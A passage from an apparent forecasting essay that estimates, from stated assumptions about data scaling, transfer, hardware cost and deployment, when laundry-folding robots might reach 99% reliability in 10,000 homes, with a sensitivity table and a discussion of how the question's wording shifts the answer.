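- **Reliability.** Failures fall as a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent α of 0.5. Sartor and Thompson cite a study by Lin and colleagues that found exponents between about 0.45 and 0.84, but for the number of different objects and places in the training data and not for hours.
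- **Transfer.** A robot that fails on 5% of garments in a familiar setting, as Physical Intelligence's did with T-shirts and shorts, fails four times as often in a strange home, or on 20%.
- **Data.** The stock of useful recordings triples every year. Generalist's grew from 270,000 to 500,000 hours in five months, which would be more than a fourfold increase over a year.
- **Hardware cost.** A durable enough robot falls below $20,000 in four years. If 1X's NEO is good enough, the wait is zero. If the job takes something like Figure's humanoid, at $130,000, and prices fall by a fifth each year, it is about eight years.
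- **Deployment.** Going from a working robot to 10,000 homes takes three years of testing, manufacturing and setting up repairs.

Failures have to fall from 20% to 1%, a factor of 20. Tripling the data multiplies them by 3^−0.5, or 0.58, each year, so the time needed is

ln 20 ÷ (0.5 × ln 3) ≈ 5.5 years.

Hardware can improve at the same time, so only the slower of the two affects the forecast. Adding three years for deployment gives 8.5 years from December 2026, or the middle of 2035. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

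| Assumption | Middle value | Range | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data: yearly growth | 3-fold | 5-fold to 2-fold | 7.0 to 11.6 |
| Transfer: increase in failures in a strange home | 4 times | 2 to 8 times | 7.2 to 9.7 |
| Reliability: exponent α | 0.5 | 0.8 to 0.3 | 7.0 to 12.1 |
| Hardware: years to a $20,000 robot | 4 | 0 to 8 | 8.5 to 11.0 |
| Deployment: years to 10,000 homes | 3 | 1 to 8 | 6.5 to 13.5 |

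The robots arrive in 2029 if every assumption takes its best value and in 2052 if every one takes its worst. Levine's forecast of 2030 is near the early end of this range, even though it was for a robot that does all the housework. However, he didn't specify 99% success, and a lower success rate takes less time to reach. At 90%, development time falls from 5.5 years to little more than one, but the total falls only to seven years because the hardware still has to get cheaper.

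The wording of the question affects the forecast more than any single change in the table. A robot that folds 99% of garments correctly gets through a basket of 20 without a mistake only 82% of the time (0.99²⁰). If "99% success" means that 99% of baskets are perfect, the failure rate per garment has to fall to 0.05%, and the total rises from 8.5 years to 13.9. Two forecasters who agree about everything in robotics could therefore differ by five years if one counts garments and the other counts baskets.

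The calculation can account for what language models might contribute, but it does not use the label "hard". If their common sense halved the extra failures in unfamiliar homes, so that a robot started with a failure rate of 12.5% instead of 20%, the wait would shorten by about 0.9 years. If no_op is right that computing power is the key, and developers could use it to generate recordings, the stock of data might grow fivefold each year instead of threefold, which would shorten the wait by a year and a half. Growth faster than that would save no more time. With these numbers, even if perfect software arrived tomorrow, making robots cheaper and getting them into homes would still take seven years.
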